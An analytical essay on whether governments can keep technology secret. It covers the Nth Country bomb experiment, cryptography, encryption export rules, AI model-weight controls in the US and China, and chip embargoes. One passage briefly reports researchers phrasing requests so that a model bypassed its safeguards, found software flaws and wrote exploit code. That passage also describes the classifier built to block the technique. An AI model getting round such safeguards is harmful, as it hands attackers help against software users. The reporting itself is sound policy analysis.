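In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how far a country could get toward a nuclear bomb without secret information. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a militarily significant bomb from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build a bomb.

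The National Security Archive (2025), an American group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked. The physicists had a library, unclassified technical support and the use of the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expressions would give them a clue. They chose a plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. A uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type would have been quicker to design, but they found plutonium more interesting and thought it had more potential.

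By the end of 1966, after three person-years of work, they had a bomb design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The bomb would have been too large for a missile but would have fit in an aeroplane or truck. After their final briefing, a Livermore weapons designer told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The experiment's result is narrower than the claim, sometimes drawn from it, that anyone can build a nuclear weapon. All three men ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the same weapons designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known. Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test the practical skills of machining plutonium or shaping explosives. The report estimated that the plutonium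 plant would cost $60 million and employ several hundred people. The three physicists' salaries and access to published literature were a small part of the total cost, which is why control of nuclear materials has mattered more than secrecy about design.

The government still treats the experiment's reading list as secret. Reviewers blacked out the title of every public source the physicists had consulted, because together the titles would show a reader where to look.

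Fifteen years after the experiment began, the born-secret doctrine came before a court. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his account as an argument against nuclear secrecy. The government sued, and in March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing it. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb faster.

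The ban lasted about six months, and the lawsuit probably did more to spread the secret than the article would have. Officials could not explain why the article was dangerous without implying that Morland had got the main points right. A researcher working for the defence found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where they had ended up after a declassification error. Other amateurs tried to work out the secret themselves. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from one of them, the computer programmer Charles Hansen, that contained much the same information as the article, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

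No appeals court ruled on whether the government may suppress an idea that a citizen worked out unaided. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb.

### Two inventions of public-key cryptography

Cryptography doesn't require hard-to-get materials such as plutonium. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to find a safe way to share a secret key. By early 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ had shown that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one private for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical way to do this, but Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the agency, found one in 1973.

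Cocks's method is almost the same as the one now called RSA. In RSA, the receiver chooses two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and another number, *e*. To send a message *m*, written as a number, the sender calculates *c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The receiver has a private number *d*, chosen so that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The receiver recovers the message by calculating *c*ᵈ mod *n*.

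Suppose *p* is 3, *q* is 11, *e* is 3 and *d* is 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ mod 33, which is 31, and 31⁷ mod 33 is 4 again. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find *d* from the published numbers.

Academics in the United States soon found the same things without knowing of the British work.

| Idea | In secret at GCHQ | In public | Lead |
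|---|---|---|---|
| Separate public and private keys | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| A working method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a shared key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997. By then the methods already protected payments across the internet, so the disclosure revealed only that GCHQ had thought of them first. The agency seems to have made little use of its lead, partly because the computers of the time were slow.

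Secrecy probably did delay the public discovery by some years, since academics could have started from Ellis's idea in 1970. Researchers outside government caught up because computer networks had given them a reason to work on the problem. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, was working on a related idea in 1974, so at least three of these groups were close to the answer within a few years.

A more obscure secret in the same field lasted much longer. In 1974 IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack such ciphers. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. Two Israeli academics published the technique in 1990. Few people outside government designed or attacked such ciphers in the 1970s, and no customer was asking for a way to break them.

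### The dispute over encryption exports

American officials tried to slow academic cryptography as it grew. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such research might break the arms-export rules. In 1978 the patent office put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew the order within months after a public outcry. The NSA settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication.

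In the 1990s the dispute moved to software. Encryption was on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for ordinary software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, using his institute's machines, took about eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. The version for American customers used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

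Individuals easily got around the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into computers. The State Department allowed another programmer, Phil Karn, to export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing code from the same book.

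Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. A district court held that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Software companies also complained that they were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell stronger products.

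The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. At the end of 1996, it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. It also let programmers post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government.

The controls did little to limit who understood strong encryption, but they did limit who used it, because companies such as Netscape and Microsoft had too much to lose to act as Zimmermann had. For most of the 1990s, a typical computer user outside North America had weak encryption unless they looked for something better. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

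### The measured cost of secrecy orders

Gross used the American patent secrecy orders of the Second World War to estimate how much research failed to happen because an idea was secret, which case histories can't show. The patent office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. Any one of four government agencies could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. On 30 November 1945, the office cancelled nearly all of them at once, leaving fewer than 800 in force.

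Officials picked out the important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as public patents of the same kind and year. Gross therefore used differences in how long patents stayed secret. An invention from 1940 might stay secret for years before the mass cancellation, while one from 1945 would come out within months. He compared each group with public patents from the same field and year. As a further check, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered keeping secret but did not.

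Among firms and inventors outside the government's main wartime research programme, longer secrecy meant less follow-on work. Relative to comparable public patents, secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations. This pattern did not appear among patents that officials had considered but not made secret, or among those of the government's research contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

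The gap came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and it later faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. The field as a whole recovered, but some firms did not go back to it. Firms with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was concentrated among small firms and those without a government customer.

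Gross tested whether secrecy also kept products off the market by searching the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The search covered only one company's catalogues, and other companies may have sold products that did the same job.

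The orders seem to have kept inventions secret. Before 1945, new terms from the titles of secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new terms did, and then their use jumped. However, word counts can't show what foreign spies learned. The citation figures are also limited, because American patents did not list earlier work until 1947 and patent examiners chose most of the references. Some firms may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents.

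### When secrecy lasts

Secrets lasted longest when few outsiders had the skills to find them. Sixteen years passed before anyone published IBM's method of attack, while the idea of public keys stayed secret for less than seven. Scientists can also organise silence more easily in a small field. Breit could censor American fission research by post because he knew most of the people in the field and a handful of editors controlled the journals.

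The need for rare equipment also helped, mainly by making the secret less useful to anyone who learned it. Dobson and Selden had a bomb design but could not have built the bomb without plutonium, whereas someone who scanned the PGP books had everything needed to run the program.

Commercial demand worked against secrecy by giving outsiders a reason to search for public-key methods and, later, software companies a reason to lobby against the export rules. In wartime, by contrast, the government was often the main customer for a secret invention, and few firms expected to sell it freely before the war ended. Gross's results suggest that the secrecy policy hurt firms without a government customer the most.

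This comparison is biased towards failures of secrecy, because it leaves out secrets that have been kept completely. Two of the wartime patent applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000, and other governments may still be keeping discoveries of the same age secret.

Research on AI algorithms has most of the features that make secrets hard to keep for long. Thousands of people have the training, and companies will pay heavily for a better method. Researchers post their own work online, so nearly all the important papers don't have to pass through one journal, as they did through the *Physical Review* in nuclear physics. The field resembles nuclear physics only in that testing an idea at full scale takes a great deal of equipment.

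Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to restrict AI research anyway, under an agreement led by the United States and China. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they work at MIRI. They would ban research that advances towards superintelligence and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The agreement would also limit computing power, and the research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from improving AI within those limits. The plan would go further than Breit's committee, which let physicists continue their research and controlled only what they published.

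A method is also harder to keep secret once customers can see its results. OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024 but hid the model's training method and most of its written reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and published the model's weights and a description of its training. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. Even without those answers, DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1's published scores that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before replying.

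## Whether governments can keep AI models from being published

A trained model is in one way easier to keep secret than the method behind it, because another team can discover the method independently but won't arrive at the same trillions of weights by accident. Until a developer releases the weights, they are stored on machines it controls, and outsiders can get them only by theft or with its permission. A government with power over the developer can therefore stop publication with a single order.

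Once a model's weights have been published, a government has no one it can order to withdraw the model. Each download is a complete working copy that its owner can run without contacting the developer and can copy again. The developer may know how often people downloaded the file from its own page, but not how many copies exist or who has them. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can add a safeguard for every user overnight.

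Copies also become the basis of other models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base, according to the National Law Review. If China ordered Alibaba to withdraw Qwen, both countries would keep the models they have and lose access only to later versions of Qwen.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests so that Fable would identify software flaws when its safeguards should have made it refuse. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

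The US Commerce Department learned of this and on 12 June sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

Officials call this an "is informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it now needs a licence for something that didn't require one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop chip shipments to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner.

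Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for the rule because the rule applied equally to Canadians.

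The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The company could therefore comply only by cutting off all users worldwide, including Americans.

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and extended this permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In the second letter, the Commerce Secretary wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). This step did not restore access to Fable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked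 Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos to approved organisations.

Lawyers doubt that the department had the authority to do this. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown adds that the department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

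The department's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what Fable can do, selling them starts to look like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review compares the answers with the finished form of an ordinary computer program, which is exempt from the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States even though skilled engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

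On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Members of both parties in the House of Representatives had already asked for an explanation, as Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

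The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly switch off a hosted model, even on weak legal grounds, but it gives little reason to think that this keeps a capability out of circulation. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's test, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to the same models can check it.

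The American government has also influenced releases without a formal order. According to DW, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, after officials asked it to. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its best product overnight.

At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives that the American off switch would hurt their companies too. By then, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. But this share had been growing for a year and a half, and an American government evaluation had already found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. The June order may have persuaded some customers to switch to Chinese models, but these figures can't show that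 it did.

### American policy on open models

The United States has so far exempted open models from its controls on weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The practical reason, according to Reddie, is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication.

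The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but it never removed it from the federal regulations. The National Law Review warns that officials could start enforcing it again without notice. Even then, the rule would apply only to companies that keep their model weights private, not to those that publish them.

The same exemption appears in a framework that the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August 2026. Under it, companies may voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. The White House has not published the framework, but people who attended the briefings say it covers only closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework also cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

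The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the same briefings that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models. Such reviews would matter most before release, when they could still lead a developer to hold something back.

Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. The companies that take part mostly want to be on good terms with the American government, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that "China doesn't care about that." The review could therefore delay the release of American models while Moonshot and Alibaba continued on their own schedules.

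American officials have looked for other ways to act against Chinese models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on companies that distil American models, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Sanctions could deter American businesses from dealing with Moonshot, and perhaps from hosting its models, but they couldn't remove the weights from a computer in Jakarta. In November the press reported a plan to have users of Chinese models disclose that they use them. This would also put pressure on businesses, but it wouldn't make the weights harder to obtain.

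Some supporters of restriction argue that free Chinese models will take away the revenue that pays for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers will pay more for the best models. If customers stop paying, they have decided that the difference is not worth the price. This is a reasonable defence of competition, but it does not answer the worry about research, because customers could be right to choose the cheaper model and still leave nobody able to afford to develop the next expensive one.

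Opponents of restriction also point to the benefits of open models for American users. An August letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on a single frontier model. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check each user's identity, which would destroy open access. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse at home. A developer can run identity checks only on its own customers, not on people who get the file from somebody else.

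### China's proposed licences

China began to act on its own models in 2026, although these models had greatly helped the reputation of its companies abroad. In July, Chinese regulators were reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on transferring model weights. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which contains a new duty and a proposal.

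The duty took effect immediately. Companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of 40 listed technologies, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists four events that trigger registration:

- selling ownership of the technology abroad;
- licensing it for use abroad;
- transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign entity;
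- anything else that the ministry later specifies.

No earlier revision of the catalogue had come with such a duty. ChinaTalk thinks the aim is to collect information before officials decide what to license.

The proposal would add the 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI; six of those would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence. China also added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the United States threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American business.

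A licence would be necessary for the core technology of a frontier model, which includes its weights, source code and architecture. A model would qualify if it met any one of three tests, as Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights);
- it ranks in the top ten on a Chinese or international leaderboard for qualities such as performance or usage.

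The tests cover different models. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model that used all of its two trillion parameters on every token would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train on ten trillion tokens, so it would meet the first two tests. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A model that used 50 billion at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but its developer would still need a licence if the full model had two trillion parameters. The developer of a smaller model trained with less compute could still need a licence because of the model's leaderboard rank.

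The third test can also come too late. People usually rank a model after they have used it, and by then an open model is already public. Moonshot, however, launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the model reached the top of a major coding leaderboard. Under the draft rules, a smaller model released in the same way could become subject to control before its weights were published.

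A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leakage could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Companies would also need a licence to export these models, unless the data is lawfully public or, under further conditions, makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total. Exporting models trained on more sensitive "core data" would be banned. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the important-data test and the size test as if a model had to meet both. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats them as separate entries, and Colville reads the draft the same way.

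The treatment of a large model would depend on how its developer offered it abroad.

| How the developer offers the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | An export, but with an automatic licence available |
| As weights licensed privately to a foreign company | An export that normally needs a licence |
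| As newly published open weights | An export, but with an automatic licence promised |
| As weights already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

China's draft focuses on model weights, which American rules exempt when a developer publishes them. It would not restrict the kind of access that the United States restricted in June.

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that automatic licences would let open-source exports go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But companies can't rely on this until the ministries publish the final procedures. Colville asks whether the licences will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. They could be both, since officials who receive every registration learn what is about to leave the country and could tighten the procedure later. In *No, China isn't killing its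 open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes that Beijing has made clear it can cut off the supply, although it has not done so.

The public could comment until 15 November. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal. The law firm also thought it was unsettled which technologies the final rules would control and which activities companies had to register in the meantime.

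### Kimi K3 and its successors

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the two-trillion threshold, but the draft would not restrict its weights because they have been public since the summer. Someone in Brazil could keep using and altering them without permission from anyone in China. Moonshot might still need a licence to export unpublished material, such as the training code or intermediate versions of the model.

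Suppose Moonshot finishes a successor with three trillion parameters after the draft becomes law. It would need a licence to send the weights abroad, however little computing power it had used to train them. It could expect an automatic licence if it posted the weights for everyone, but to sell them privately to a German carmaker it would need an ordinary licence, which it might not get. The carmaker could avoid the problem by using the model through Moonshot's own service. As drafted, the rules would favour free publication and hosted services over private sales of weights, which is a strange result for a measure meant to stop dangerous technology from leaving the country.

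The registration duty did not prevent Moonshot from posting the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, nearly three weeks after the duty took effect, whatever the company had to file. A public licence that lets foreigners use the weights looks like the second trigger on ChinaTalk's list, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of weights as an example of that trigger.

So far, China's rules have delayed very little, but they matter because officials could use them to withhold the next model. If the ministries stopped granting automatic licences, foreign users would keep K3.1 Pro but would have no newer Chinese weights to replace it. K3.1 Pro would then become less useful for frontier work as other developers moved ahead.

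### Where control remains possible

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The American and Chinese cases suggest where some of those chokepoints are.

The clearest point of control is the developer, before a model is released. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and governments know who and where they are. A government can order such a company not to publish before there are any copies to recall, and it doesn't have to reach millions of users. But the order can't bind foreign developers, who may go on publishing.

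A developer may also close its models without being ordered to. Alibaba, whose Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, released its flagship Qwen without weights. Selling access to a flagship is an ordinary commercial decision, so outsiders can't tell from the closure alone whether officials were involved. A government could prevent some open releases without announcing a ban by making hosted services more profitable or publication more difficult.

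Governments could also try to control where models are distributed. Most developers post their weights on Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying for $12.93 billion. Nvidia confirmed the purchase in September 2026 and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it has good reason to keep that promise. But it also needs the American government's permission to sell some of those chips abroad. In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent a private letter that stopped Nvidia's sales of one chip to China, and the company took a charge of $5.5 billion. This power over exports would give the government strong leverage if it ever asked Nvidia to remove a model.

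Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for casual users to find and would cut off some of the small companies that depend on the site. Determined users could still get it from a Chinese site or from someone who had already downloaded it. They would probably find a popular model quickly and take longer to find an obscure one with few copies.

The largest models also need hardware that few people own. A cloud company can refuse to run a particular model, and a government can order it to refuse. Governments can therefore limit the use of weights they can no longer recall, though this control weakens as smaller models improve.

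Governments can also target large organisations that use models. Banks and hospitals answer to regulators, and many would drop a Chinese model if it endangered a government contract. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. A ban on their commercial use in one country probably could, because companies leave records and have something to lose. A ban on possession would be far harder to enforce, because the police would have to search private disks for files that look like any other large file.

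### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. A district court applied this reasoning to source code in Bernstein's encryption case. A publisher could argue that weights, like source code, are information that researchers study and exchange.

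Existing law gives the argument some support. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and a separate law on economic sanctions bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review traces both exceptions to the value of free access to information. Legion LegalTech raised the "informational materials" exception in its lawsuit over Fable. But the June order is an imperfect test, because Anthropic was selling access to a service and did not intend to publish the weights.

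Supporters of licensing can reply that weights differ from source code. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, and the encryption case depended partly on this. Weights are trillions of numbers, and people download them mainly to run them, not to find out what the author meant. But researchers do examine weights to understand how models work, and a licence would restrict them too.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. A government that followed this advice would not have to wait for the courts to decide the question, and its rules would be more likely to survive if the courts decided that weights are speech.

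American courts set out what such protections require in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed period. To stop a film, it had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The June letter met none of these conditions. It set no deadline and gave no detailed reasons, and a customer had to sue to bring the matter before a judge.

These safeguards would make it harder to suppress a model for political or commercial reasons, but they would also limit how long the government could hold back a dangerous one without convincing a court. Even a temporary ban can matter because AI advances so quickly. A ban as long as the six-month order against *The Progressive* would last longer than the best closed models' current lead over open ones, which is about four months.

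## Whether chips and other physical inputs can be withheld

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still try to limit who has the hardware to run them or to train a better model. Chips are easier to restrict than ideas because nobody can copy them and customs officers can count them. Developers also have to keep buying chips, because each generation soon outperforms the last. A country that loses its supplier falls further behind each year until it finds another.

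Withholding chips limits training much more than it limits use. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. He also thinks governments could track new chips far more easily than chips already sold. Smugglers leave no formal records, and states that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts.

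### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, including those designed by Nvidia's main competitors.

A foundry builds a chip's circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. A lithography machine prints each layer's pattern with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for the machines' mirrors.

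A processor also needs memory that supplies data fast enough to keep it working. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and three companies make nearly all of it. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory close together on a shared base. Server makers build the package into computers, which data centre operators install and power.

| Stage | Main suppliers | How hard they are to replace |
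|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Nobody else sells a machine |
| Making the processor | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Very hard without EUV machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Hard, though Chinese firms are trying |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Easier than lithography |
| Data centre | Many operators in many countries | Easy where there is enough electricity |

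Other countries make the EUV machines and most of the advanced processors, but the United States has power over both because the manufacturers use American parts, software and tools. On that basis, the United States claims legal authority over some foreign goods even if they never pass through the country. The Netherlands has also kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019.

According to Barnett, new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, and a way to make AI chips without today's huge factories is unlikely in the near term. China is instead trying to build the existing kind of chipmaking machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to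 the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

Western governments withheld technology from the Soviet Union and its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950 and closed in 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries, Japan and, towards the end, Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the common rules under its own laws.

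CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. Computers were mostly on the industrial list. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it. Members could approve sales of less sensitive goods on their own. They revised the lists from time to time, letting more powerful computers through as these became common.

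Members disagreed about how strict to be. American officials usually wanted longer lists than European governments and Japan, which had more trade with the East to lose. The United States also sought exceptions for its own exporters, especially in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better.

In the best-known violation, in the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping propellers. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the equipment was a simpler model. When the sale became public in 1987, American politicians accused both companies of making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

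Computers also reached the Soviet Union. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that a German dealer, Richard Müller, was sending there through a chain of companies. Such a chain could deliver individual machines to a laboratory or weapons designer but was a poor way to equip a whole economy.

The Soviet Union also copied Western designs. At the end of the 1960s, its leaders decided to base a common series of computers for the Soviet bloc on IBM's System/360. Engineers copied how the IBM machines handled instructions so that the new computers could run IBM's large stock of software, but they had to use Soviet components. IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965, and the first Soviet models went into production in about 1972. The IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and its Soviet copy, the ES-1840, went into production in 1986. These dates suggest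 a lag of five to seven years in design, but the lag in ordinary use was longer because Soviet factories made few computers and many of them were unreliable.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to CoCom, because Soviet computing had severe problems of its own. Planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets, even if customers couldn't use what they received. Several ministries built incompatible machines, and buyers got little help with software or repairs. The BESM-6, a Soviet design that entered production in 1968, could perform about a million operations a second, compared with about three million for the fastest American computer of 1964. It was a respectable machine for its time, but the factory kept making it until 1987.

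When the embargo was relaxed in the 1970s, American companies received permission to sell some large computers to the Soviet Union, including IBM machines for a truck factory on the Kama River. The Soviet lag didn't shrink noticeably in those years, which is rough evidence that the embargo wasn't the main obstacle. But imports were still limited, and CoCom probably did make good components and chipmaking equipment scarcer and more expensive for an industry that would have lagged anyway.

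China is much harder to hold back this way because it mostly lacks the domestic failings that made CoCom look effective. Its companies compete fiercely, sell electronics worldwide and employ many engineers who trained abroad.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began its current export controls on chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, handles export licences.

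| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | A new measure of chip performance, and licences for many more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
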